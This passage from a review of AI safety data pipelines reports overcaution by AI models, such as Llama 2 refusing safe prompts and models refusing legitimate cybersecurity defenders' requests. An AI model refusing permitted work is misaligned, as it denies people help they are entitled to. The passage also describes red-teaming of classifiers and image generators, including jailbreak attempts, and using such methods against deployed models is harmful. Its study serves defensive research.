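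For quality control, a program first rejects trajectories that have broken tool calls or missing steps, or that are highly repetitive. Rules and a judge model then check that the source, failure and harm match the sampled categories. About 52% of the trajectories passed. The laboratory reports a dataset of over 100,000 trajectories but does not make clear whether this is before or after filtering, so the usable number could be little more than half that. If the trajectories were evenly spread, each of the 1,120 combinations would have about 89 at the higher figure and 46 at the lower.

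Examples that fail the checks are unlikely to be spread evenly across categories. Some combinations make little sense, such as a wasteful but otherwise correct execution that causes psychological harm, and these are presumably more likely to fail. The final dataset can therefore be uneven even if the sampler starts with balanced categories.

The results also suggest that the 14 failure types may be hard to tell apart from a trajectory alone. The laboratory built a test set of 500 trajectories with the same method but different tools. Its best small model judged 92.8% of them correctly as safe or unsafe. On the unsafe ones, a version trained for diagnosis identified the source of the risk 82.0% of the time, the harm 58.4% and the type of failure 32.4%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the four models whose votes helped to set the test labels, matched the final failure-type label 20.4% and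 17.6% of the time. The pipeline may therefore be sampling evenly from categories that neither a classifier nor the labellers can reliably recognise.

### Constitutional Classifiers as a data pipeline

Sharma and colleagues describe more fully how synthetic data are used to build a working safeguard, though they withhold some details for security. Their classifiers are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of their colleagues provided expertise on these harms.

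The process starts with two sets of rules. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the harmful rules cover acquiring, producing and weaponizing chemicals under the strictest international controls, and getting round those controls. The harmless rules are much longer and fall into three groups:

- Harmless chemistry, such as explaining common medicines, cooking or the chemistry taught in schools.
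- Harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making counterfeit money.
- Harmless requests on other subjects, such as writing a film review or a workout plan.

Counterfeiting is labeled harmless here because the classifier is meant to detect only one kind of harm, and the chatbot's own training should handle other crimes. A developer who reused these labels to train a general guard model would teach it to allow fraud.

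The group of harmless requests on other subjects also includes entries such as "increasing concentration when working" and "developing release systems for a computer program", which share words with the harmful rules but have a different meaning. These hard negatives are written into the specification, so the generator produces them without anyone having to invent each one.

A helpful-only model writes requests for the categories in both lists, then harmful and harmless responses to them. After the refusal filter, the researchers alter the examples in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the chatbot's background instructions and adding disguises that attackers commonly use. An altered example keeps its original label, so one labelled example becomes several. Classifiers generally caught more attacks as the researchers added data and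 used more kinds of alteration.

An alteration can also change what a request means, which would make its label wrong. Sharma and colleagues checked their test prompts for this by comparing the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original, and removed prompts whose answers no longer overlapped enough.

The training data also include ordinary harmless requests and responses, which the researchers collected from contractors, not customers. Both these and the synthetic harmless data help limit false positives.

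The team also got data from a model that wrote new attacks. They found that this data improved the first classifiers. They left it out of a later system because its "benign" examples were too close to what the rules counted as harmful, which made the labels noisier.

The researchers then trained two classifiers, one for requests and one for responses. Both worked best when training started from a language model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. A model with that training may, for example, treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a constitution that covers only chemical weapons.

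The response classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, so that it can stop a harmful answer partway through. But the data have only one label for each complete response, so the researchers trained the classifier to predict that label after every token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. This means that an innocent sentence at the start of a harmful answer is still labeled "harmful" in training.

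Finally, the researchers chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on three sets of ordinary or deliberately tricky requests.

### What the harmless rules add

Because of those limits, a classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions high scores needs a higher threshold and therefore catches fewer attacks.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by retraining the classifiers without the synthetic examples from the harmless rules, while keeping the ordinary harmless data. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness, their measure of how well the classifiers catch attacks, by over 40%. They attribute the gain to a clearer boundary around the harmless requests used to set the threshold.

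In a second test, the researchers removed the three groups of harmless rules one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the response classifier, so even the rules about film reviews and workout plans helped. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

This is some of the most direct evidence that specifying what is permitted improves a classifier, but it does not fully isolate the effect of the rules. The version without them also had fewer harmless examples, so part of the gain may come from having more examples or a better balance between the two labels. A test that replaced the missing examples with the same number of harmless ones generated without the rules would separate these explanations. The experiment also did not test whether rules written by chemists do better than a list drafted by a model.

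Researchers can also revise the rules to correct a classifier's mistakes. In preliminary work, the researchers looked for harmless subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives.

### The prototype and the later system

Sharma and colleagues evaluated two systems, and people often combine the best result of each. In their announcement, the prototype resisted human attackers but refused too much and cost too much to run. The updated version had low refusal rates, and they assessed it with automated tests.

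| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Data from the attack-writing model | Yes | No |
| Test | People: 405 invited, about 183 active, over 3,000 estimated hours | Automated: attacks held out from training |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model | Over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |
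| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Extra inference cost | High | 23.7% |

The prototype showed impressive resistance, but it refused 44% of its traffic, which is too much for a usable chatbot. The estimate of 3,000 hours is cautious because it comes from the lower end of a range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, based on usage logs and the participants' own reports.

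The later system's 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to a net 19 additional refusals. Its narrower subject probably helped. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. That version resisted a replayed sample of the human attacks better than the prototype did, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

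The later classifiers wrongly block chemistry questions more often than average traffic, which contains little chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, they blocked 3.4% in addition to those the chatbot itself refused. They wrongly flagged 26.05% of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions. One reason may be that the rules for harmless content stop at roughly school level, but the researchers mainly blame the classifiers' limited understanding and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

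### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's new version of the system. The data pipeline is essentially the same, and most of the improvements are in how the classifiers use the data.

The original system classified requests and responses separately. The new one classifies each response together with its request, because a response can look harmless until it is read with the request. The team found that their existing request classifier could already do this, so they needed no new kind of training data.

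They also added a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). The probe screens all traffic with little compute and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training examples, and more did not improve it, so generating more of the same data can stop helping a small classifier.

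The probe's training also accounts for harmful answers that begin with a harmless sentence. Each token is weighted in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's current harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant that the researchers set to 1. A token with a score of 3 therefore counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless response, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

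Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% more computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. That drop is calculated from a 0.38-point figure from 2025, which came from a different constitution and different traffic. In the technical paper, Cunningham and colleagues also give a figure of 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of the older design, and the new system refuses about a third less often than that. Two intermediate versions refused even less often, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more computation.

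The evidence for greater resistance is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, human attackers found one serious weakness in the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the old rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would have a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no more resistant. Anthropic says that no attacker has found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most questions in a subject, against the new system. It also says that a bug bounty found one against the original, while the 2025 paper reports none from the prototype's programme.

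Classifiers of this kind now distinguish some of Anthropic's products. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from 2026, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the general release version, has extra protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It scores close to Mythos 5 when its classifiers do not trigger, and close to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they do. A false positive can therefore leave a legitimate biologist with less capable help.

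Cunningham and colleagues suggest three changes to the data for future versions. They propose improving it with automated red-teaming, in which a model writes the attacks, and generating examples aimed at the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests. They also suggest making the examples more like real traffic, which a constitution and a set of quotas cannot do by themselves.

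## How much do the generated examples cover, and what do they miss?

A dataset can meet all its quotas and still lack the requests that cause trouble after launch. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of harm, users, languages and forms that a dataset represents. Developers can't calculate it exactly because no complete list of what is relevant exists, so they rely on three partial measures.

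### Three measures of coverage

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled share | subcategories with enough examples ÷ all subcategories | Which listed harms lack examples | Harms missing from the list, or repetition inside a subcategory |
| Semantic spread | average difference in meaning between examples, or the variety of places, groups or topics they mention | Whether the examples repeat each other | Whether the differences matter for safety |
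| Real-use match | real users' harmful requests that have a counterpart in the dataset ÷ all the harmful requests collected from real users | Harms that the taxonomy's writers overlooked | Harms that nobody has attempted yet, or that the logs don't reveal |

The parcel company in the earlier example wanted ten complaints in each of 72 cells. If it gets them, its filled share is 100%. But if 15% of its real complaints are about customs charges, which aren't on its list, its real-use match can't exceed 85%, however many examples the model writes. Asking for complaints about a wider range of parcel contents, such as musical instruments and clothes, would increase the semantic spread but wouldn't help the classifier recognize complaints about customs charges.

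The filled share is the easiest of these measures to get, since a program can calculate it from the stored labels, but it is only as reliable as those labels.

To measure semantic spread, a program converts each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then averages the distances between pairs of examples. Another method is to count what the examples mention, such as places, and calculate the Shannon entropy:

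H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to place i. The entropy, H, is high when there are many places and they come up about equally often. It is easier to interpret as 2^H, the number of equally common places that would have the same entropy. If four places each get a quarter of the mentions, the entropy is 2, equivalent to four equally common places. If one gets 85% and the other three get 5% each, the entropy is 0.85, equivalent to only 1.8.

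The match with real use is the most informative measure and the hardest to obtain. Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that even 1,000 are hard to collect, and a random sample of that size would still have a 37% chance of missing a harm that makes up one in every thousand harmful requests (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Logs also come only from existing users, so a company entering a new country has none from that country. People therefore need to keep looking for new categories in live traffic after launch.

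### Judging coverage by one's own taxonomy

An experiment in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limits of the filled share. The researchers built a taxonomy with eight broad categories and 2,255 lowest-level terms, which they call descriptors. A program sampled descriptors, adjusting the odds to spread the questions evenly, and GPT-3.5 wrote 128,766 test questions about them.

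The researchers compared their self-harm questions with those in BeaverTails, an older dataset whose makers collected prompts first and categorised them afterwards. The researchers used keywords and manual review to sort its 148 self-harm prompts into their own taxonomy. Most fell under a few descriptors, such as suicide, and almost none were about emotional harm. Their own set had about 10,000 self-harm questions spread evenly across the taxonomy.

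Part of this difference comes from the size of the datasets. The self-harm branch has 89 descriptors, so the 148 prompts in BeaverTails average fewer than two per descriptor, compared with about 112 in the new set. Even assigning those 148 prompts to descriptors uniformly at random would leave about 17 descriptors empty.

The comparison is also circular, because a dataset generated evenly from a taxonomy will cover that taxonomy better than a dataset made without it. BeaverTails has a gap only if the missing descriptors belong in the taxonomy, which is debatable. GPT-4 drafted most of the taxonomy by analogy with an existing one for social bias, and the researchers refined it through repeated exchanges with the model. The self-harm branch includes melancholy, chronic indecision and extreme sports without safety measures. AILuminate's standard excludes extreme sports from self-harm, so under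 that standard their absence from a dataset is not a gap. Some descriptors, such as "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing", are also nearly the same, so generating examples for both adds little variety.

An even spread may not be the right target. If most people who ask a chatbot about self-harm ask about suicide, BeaverTails may resemble real use more closely than the evenly spread set does. The researchers did not compare either dataset with real requests, so it is unclear which is closer.

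Zhang and colleagues also checked their taxonomy against categories that other people had chosen, which is a more convincing test. Their taxonomy included 12 of BeaverTails's 14 harm categories and had related entries for the other two. But this only shows that the two lists agree at a broad level. NodeSyn's third level provides somewhat better evidence for fine detail, since it produced more failures and not just more filled cells.

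### Seed2Harvest: expanding prompts that people wrote

A developer can also have a model vary prompts that people have already used successfully. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call Seed2Harvest, on image generators. Their seeds came from Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge in which members of the public looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led to harmful pictures.

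The challenge produced 6,105 prompts, or 3,748 after the researchers removed duplicates. Participants also explained how each prompt worked, and the researchers sorted these explanations into themes to identify seven general strategies. Some rely on ambiguity in language, while others change the places or groups of people in a prompt to see whether the pictures become stereotyped.

Sexual content had eight times as many prompts as hate, so the researchers chose 250 seeds from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual content and violence), drawing on as many participants as possible. For each seed and strategy, four language models each wrote five variations, and a program kept four of these 20 that differed in meaning. With seven strategies, this would have made 28 new prompts for each seed, or 28,000 in total, but the models refused to vary some of the most sensitive seeds, so the final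 number was 27,650.

The computing took about 12 hours, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months. Five image generators then made one picture for each new prompt, and three automated classifiers checked the pictures.

The researchers compared the results with three baselines: the 1,000 human seeds, prompts the models wrote from the seeds without a strategy, and 1,050 prompts the models wrote from the strategies without a seed. The table's last column converts the reported entropy into the number of equally common places that would give the same entropy.

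| Prompt set | Flagged by NudeNet (%) | Flagged by Stable Diffusion filter (%) | Flagged by Q16 (%) | Distinct places | Equivalent number of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 58 | 39 |
| Seeds without strategies | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 186 | 81 |
| Strategies without seeds | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 130 | 64 |
| Seed2Harvest | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 535 | 179 |

### Did the expanded prompts still work?

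Quaye and colleagues describe Seed2Harvest's success rate as comparable to that of the human prompts. The averages across the three classifiers are close (26.3% against 25.0%), but the rates differ substantially on each classifier. Compared with the human seeds, the flagged share was a quarter lower on NudeNet, which detects nudity, over a third lower on Q16, and more than twice as high on the Stable Diffusion filter.

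The fall on Q16 is the most worrying result, because that classifier also covers violence, hate and bias. Seed2Harvest had the lowest Q16 score of the four sets, even though one purpose of combining seeds with strategies was to find a wider range of harms. The researchers emphasise that its results were more consistent across classifiers, and it did avoid the near-zero scores that both machine-written baselines got on the Stable Diffusion filter.

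However, the comparison is unfair to Seed2Harvest in one respect. The human prompts were scored on pictures that participants picked out and submitted as harmful, whereas Seed2Harvest's prompts were scored on every picture the generators made. No classifier flagged more than 41% of the pictures in the human set, even though people had judged them harmful. One reason may be that a stereotype is often visible only across several pictures. If every picture for a neutral prompt shows the same ethnic group, each one may be acceptable on its own.

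The Stable Diffusion filter compares pictures with a list of sexual concepts, but it flagged 40.7% of the pictures generated from bias seeds, about the same share as from sexual seeds (39.6%). Either the variations drifted towards sexual content or the filter flagged many harmless pictures. People would need to check a sample to find out which.

An earlier 2024 project, *Lexically-constrained automated prompt augmentation*, expanded prompts from the same challenge using only two strategies. Its machine-written prompts caused failures involving inappropriate content about 72% as often as the human prompts did. Some loss of effectiveness therefore seems normal when a model varies human prompts, though a developer may accept it in return for many more prompts.

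### What the 20-fold increase means

The number of distinct places rose from 58 to 535, about ninefold. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the work, reports a larger increase in geographic and demographic coverage, averaging about 20-fold across Adversarial Nibbler and two other collections of prompts. Effectiveness was again comparable to the human prompts. The average depends heavily on how much each collection covered at the start. A collection that went from 5 places to 200 would contribute a 40-fold increase but still have far fewer places than the expanded Nibbler set.

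The ninefold increase in distinct places is less impressive given that the expanded set has about 28 times as many prompts as the seed set. It has 19 distinct places per 1,000 prompts, compared with 58 in the seed set. A few places account for many of the mentions, so the equivalent number of equally common places rose only 4.6-fold. A fairer test would draw 1,000 prompts at random from the expanded set, count the distinct places, and repeat this many times.

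The strategies also affect the count directly. One of the seven changed the place in the prompt and another changed the group of people, and each produced about 3,950 prompts. Models that followed these instructions would therefore have produced more places and groups. The extra places are useful for testing whether a generator treats countries differently. But changing the country usually tests the same harm in another setting, so nine times as many places does not mean nine times as many kinds of harm.

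Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that if the seeds lack linguistic or cultural variety, the variations may repeat or amplify existing biases instead of revealing new weaknesses. They also note that the language models learned mostly from English text, so some prompts about other cultures may rely on stereotypes or oversimplify. A prompt can therefore count as coverage of a country even if it reflects only what such a model associates with that country.

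### Place names and local harms

Several of the same researchers later collected prompts from people who live in the places concerned. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. After workshops on AI safety, 524 people submitted 26,139 examples of failures by image generators, produced with 20,553 distinct prompts. Local lecturers supervised the work and checked the submissions.

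Some harms did not fit existing safety frameworks. In Nigeria, participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft there. Others reported pictures that broke religious norms, ignored local customs or contained ominous symbols. Seed2Harvest could add "Nigeria" to a prompt and record another place, but neither a nudity detector nor most reviewers from elsewhere would flag a cat's eye.

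The prompts also mentioned a wider range of local food, art and customs than those from Adversarial Nibbler, and many mixed English with local languages. This part of the comparison is weaker because the new collection has almost nine times as many submissions as the Nibbler sample. The research team had also encouraged participants to draw on their surroundings and everyday language, so the prompts may be more local than what people in these regions normally type. The new kinds of harm are better evidence, because a single clear example can show that a framework lacks a category.

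The project also shows that people can produce this kind of data in large quantities, though the work is expensive and can be distressing. The plan gave each university 12 weeks to collect 5,000 prompts, and payments averaged $120 to $150 per person. In Punjab, where the team had paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

### Do seeds narrow the search?

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that methods that start from human-written seed prompts produce requests too similar to the originals and so miss many of a model's weaknesses.

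Their evidence does not settle the matter for Seed2Harvest. They measured the distance between embeddings, which shows whether prompts differ but not whether they concern different harms. They compared their system with techniques that mostly reword or disguise a seed, not with a method that combines many people's seeds with a set of strategies. Their system also starts from descriptions of imaginary people, which also influence what the model writes.

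The Seed2Harvest baselines suggest the opposite, at least for geography. Examples generated with seeds but no strategies mentioned 186 places, while those generated with strategies but no seeds mentioned 130. If the two sets were similar in size, the seeds widened the range of places. But those 1,000 seeds came from many participants in an international challenge. Ten seeds from one employee might well have the effect Diao and colleagues describe.

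An experiment could separate these explanations. The same model would write the same number of prompts from each of three starting points: human seeds with strategies, category names with written rules, and descriptions of users. Before the experiment, another team would collect harms from real use and keep them hidden. Each set's score would be the number of distinct hidden harms it contained. Repeating the test with fewer seeds, or with seeds from a less varied group of writers, would show how much the result depends on the seed collection.

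Developers can combine model-generated and human-written prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had a model write prompts for each risk category to cover more topics, then added human-written ones because he found them more nuanced.

### Reused datasets pass on their categories

Many researchers take their prompts from an existing dataset. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had done so. Two sampled harmful instructions from AdvBench, a popular benchmark, and another used BeaverTails. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it also means adopting someone else's decisions about what counts as harmful.

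These decisions affect how researchers judge coverage. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every risk category in a published taxonomy. That reasoning holds only if the taxonomy includes every risk that matters. The interviewers found that practitioners rarely asked whether the taxonomy was complete or balanced, and nothing in the practitioners' results would reveal a harm outside it.

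Reusing a dataset can also reproduce its repetition. An interviewee who had worked with BeaverTails said that it listed over 100 harmful actions, but that most of the sentences reworded the same action. Another found many AdvBench prompts that differed only superficially. Some researchers correct the datasets they reuse. One removed 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. Missing categories are much harder to notice than bad labels, because only the labels appear in the data.

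Data from real users can have the same problem. One interviewee searched real conversations for harmful requests with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept those whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful, so the dataset excluded any harm that either tool failed to recognise. The original Llama Guard, for example, was trained on very few prompts about suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had written so few in 2022. That gap could therefore recur in a later collection of real conversations. A developer who used that collection to measure the real-use match would overestimate it.

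Making a new dataset doesn't necessarily solve this, because practitioners who started from scratch usually took their categories from established taxonomies. One team that built a dataset about social stigmas asked people for suggestions and read earlier papers, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Two other teams worked from what people had typed to chatbots. One chose 22 categories before the sessions began, while the other grouped the conversations into six afterwards. Grouping afterwards is more likely to reveal something unexpected, but it relies more on the researcher's judgement.

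Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend defining risks with subject experts and the groups who will use the system. None of the 22 practitioners they interviewed had done red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so large AI companies may work differently. Interviews also can't show how often an inherited category list led to a failure in a real product.

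### What does adapting a taxonomy to one country add?

Researchers in South Korea adapted existing taxonomies. *AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean dataset for testing AI systems that produce text, images, video and audio. Specialists in AI, education and psychology reviewed existing taxonomies and selected 35 risks, 30 from AIR 2024 and five from a list by MIT FutureTech, a research group.

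People wrote AssurAI's examples, so it is evidence about taxonomies but not about machine generation. Five research laboratories wrote the first 10% as seeds, and crowdworkers wrote the rest by following the seeds and a set of guidelines. Three people independently annotated each of the 11,480 examples, and experts regularly reviewed the data.

None of the 35 risks on the list has a name or definition that refers to Korea. The five from MIT FutureTech concern broad effects on society, such as growing inequality, overreliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy. They are useful additions to a list based on laws and company policies, but they apply equally well to other countries. Knowledge of Korea went into choosing the risks and writing the guidelines and examples. An example of hate speech can refer to groups and insults that a translated English dataset would not include.

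Adaptation can also remove risks. The specialists considered whether each risk was internationally recognised, relevant to Korea and easy to build data for. The last criterion is practical, but it could exclude a serious risk because examples of it were hard to write.

The finished dataset has examples of all 35 risks, but this 100% coverage doesn't show how unevenly the examples are distributed. Discriminatory activities have 1,000 examples and privacy violations have 900, while the other 33 risks average 290 each. The team deliberately included more examples of the first two because they have many subtypes.

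Lim and colleagues tested four openly available language models on the text examples. A judge model rated the answers from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe), and the models' average scores ranged from 3.3 to 3.9. The dataset can therefore distinguish between models, but these results don't show that local adaptation found failures an ordinary dataset would have missed. To test that, researchers could translate an unadapted dataset into Korean, match the number of examples for each risk, and ask Korean reviewers to judge the answers to both sets. The benefit of adaptation would be finding failures that appeared only with the local examples.

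AssurAI and the collection from Ghana, Nigeria and India are also likely to capture different harms. The Korean team began with existing categories, so they would probably have put an unfamiliar harm under the nearest category or left it out. Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to explain what was wrong with each picture, so participants could report a harm that had no category yet. A developer could give those explanations to a model as seeds for new examples, as long as local reviewers checked that the examples still described the same harm.

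## Why do people concentrate on borderline cases?

A dataset can cover every kind of harm on a developer's list and still produce a poor guard model, because a classifier can score well on obvious examples without learning what makes them harmful. Developers therefore devote much of their human effort to borderline cases, where topic and wording aren't enough to tell whether content is permitted.

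### Learning the word instead of the intent

Suppose one person asks a chatbot how to burn down a rival's shop without getting caught. Another, a fire investigator, asks whether a pour pattern on a shop floor suggests that someone used an accelerant, a substance that makes fire spread faster. Only the first request is harmful, but the second contains more arson terms.

Suppose a developer trains a guard model on 1,000 obviously harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones about recipes and homework. The word "accelerant" appears in 90 of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones. A classifier learns to rely on whatever predicts the labels, so this one will probably treat the word as strong evidence of harm and block the investigator's request.

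If the developer replaces 89 of the recipe and homework requests with questions from investigators, forensic scientists and fire-safety teachers that use the word, the word becomes equally common under both labels and no longer predicts the label by itself. The classifier then has to rely on another difference, which the developer hopes will be what the person is trying to do.

The investigator's question is a hard negative. It forms a paired counterfactual with the arson request, meaning that the two share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, and therefore have opposite labels.

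A model can score well by using shortcuts. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. A model that saw only the second sentence should have done little better than guessing, but it reached 69% accuracy by using patterns in how people had written the examples. When the researchers retrained it on data that included examples edited to reverse their labels, its accuracy fell to 44%.

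### Small edits that reverse the label

Crowdworkers made those edits by revising one of the two sentences so that the correct answer changed, while keeping most of the text. The researchers then trained models that could read both sentences:

| Training examples | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on edited pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
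| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

On the edited pairs, a model trained on 8,300 examples that included edits scored slightly higher than one trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. Ordinary data rarely contain two examples that differ only in the detail that matters, so a model needs many ordinary examples to learn which detail that is. But on the original pairs, the model trained with edits scored 4.3 points lower than one trained on 8,300 examples without them.

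Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the editors' style, since the same process produced the edited training and test examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found a pattern consistent with this when testing models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Crowdworkers' edits helped most when the test examples were also human edits, while machine-written edits did better on most tests from other sources. A model can evidently write useful edits when the label is as simple as a reviewer's opinion. It is less clear whether it can do so for a safety policy, because it has to identify exactly where the policy's boundary lies.

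Researchers also use small edits for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) start from one example and define a contrast set as any sample of labelled examples within a chosen distance of it. Their measure, contrast consistency, requires a model to label every example in the set correctly. A guard that blocks both the arsonist and the investigator has an accuracy of 50% on that pair and a consistency of zero.

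Edits can also leave shortcuts in place. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses what happens when a label depends on several features but the editors change only a few. The unchanged features appear under both labels, so they look irrelevant even though they matter. According to the paper, this can easily happen when workers rely on simple patterns. If the harmless version in every pair of a safety dataset began with the user's profession, a classifier might learn to label a prompt harmless whenever the user claims to be an investigator, and give little weight to the request itself.

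### Hate speech: writing against the classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, combined label-reversing edits with the kind of repeated attacks that Dinan and colleagues had used. They trained 20 annotators, and two experts in online hate supervised the work. The researchers trained the first classifier on 11 older datasets with 468,928 entries. In each of four rounds, the annotators wrote text to fool the current classifier, and the team trained a new one with the added data.

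From the second round on, half of the new entries were edited versions of original ones. An annotator might redirect an insult from a minority to the local council, turn an attack into praise, or quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The edits had to be realistic and as small as possible, but the new label had to be clear. Another annotator checked every edit, and three to five others checked each original entry that the classifier had mislabelled. Disputed entries went to the experts.

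The second round showed that people can also produce repetitive data. Some annotators reused one sentence and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover many groups and partly because the sentence reliably fooled the classifier. Such templates soon become easy to classify, so the researchers banned them. The classifier also performed substantially worse on entries by annotators whose work the researchers had kept out of training. From then on, they tested it on a mixture of entries by annotators whose work was in the training data and annotators whose work wasn't.

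The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests for particular weaknesses, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. This supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the edits contributed, because each classifier also had more data than the one before and the annotators wrote new attacks as well as edits.

### XSTest's safe prompts

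*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to chatbots that refuse too much. The researchers wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in killing a Python process (stopping a program). Others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or request private information about a fictional character. The researchers used dictionaries and GPT-4 for ideas, and varied the vocabulary and grammar within each type.

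They then made small changes to the safe prompts to produce 200 unsafe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without these contrasts, a chatbot that answered everything would have had a perfect score. One model they tested, from the French company Mistral, refused almost none of the safe prompts but answered even the most unsafe ones.

Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With its original background instructions, it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without them, the rates fell to 14% and 15.6%. With the instructions, it fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violent words in a safe context such as a game, often while acknowledging that context. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. These results are for 2023 models, but the test is still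 in use.

XSTest's prompts are deliberately easy for people to judge. Nobody needs expertise to see that killing a computer program is harmless. The fire investigator's question is harder to judge because an arsonist might ask it too.

### Requests that an attacker could also send

Many borderline questions come from cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made while defending live computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

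Those figures imply that only about 5% of the requests contained the listed words, and that these requests accounted for about 38 of the 291 refusals. The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the words and claims of authorization together scored 0.572, while those based on numerical representations of each request's meaning scored 0.827. So the models tended to refuse requests that resembled other refused requests in meaning, rather than simply reacting to a list of words. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, gives a simpler account for general readers, in which vocabulary is the strongest signal.

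A good hard negative in training data needs to be close to a harmful request in subject and detail, not just share a word with it.

Claims of authorization made the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers also report that the models refused 50% of requests with both a claim and a listed word, but judging by the published rates, there were only about ten such requests.

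The models had some reason for suspicion, since an attacker can make the same claim. A guard model trained on paired counterfactuals can therefore learn to recognise intent only if something in the text reveals it. If an attacker and a defender send identical requests, a classifier that reads only the text cannot block one and allow the other. Somebody has to decide whether the benefit to defenders justifies the help to attackers, or give the system reliable information about who the user is, as Campbell and colleagues recommend.

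Recognising that a request is ambiguous doesn't settle how to respond to it. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm. US government experts helped define its scope and categories. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the 600 questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The developers tested about 30 models and found that the models usually answered even the questions they had identified as dual-use. The developers had expected more refusals when risk was high and benefit low, but found no such pattern.

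### How a red team scores a dual-use request

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI's testers handle this problem. Scale AI sells red-teaming to AI developers, companies and governments, so the article is partly an advertisement, but the procedure is specific enough to assess on its merits.

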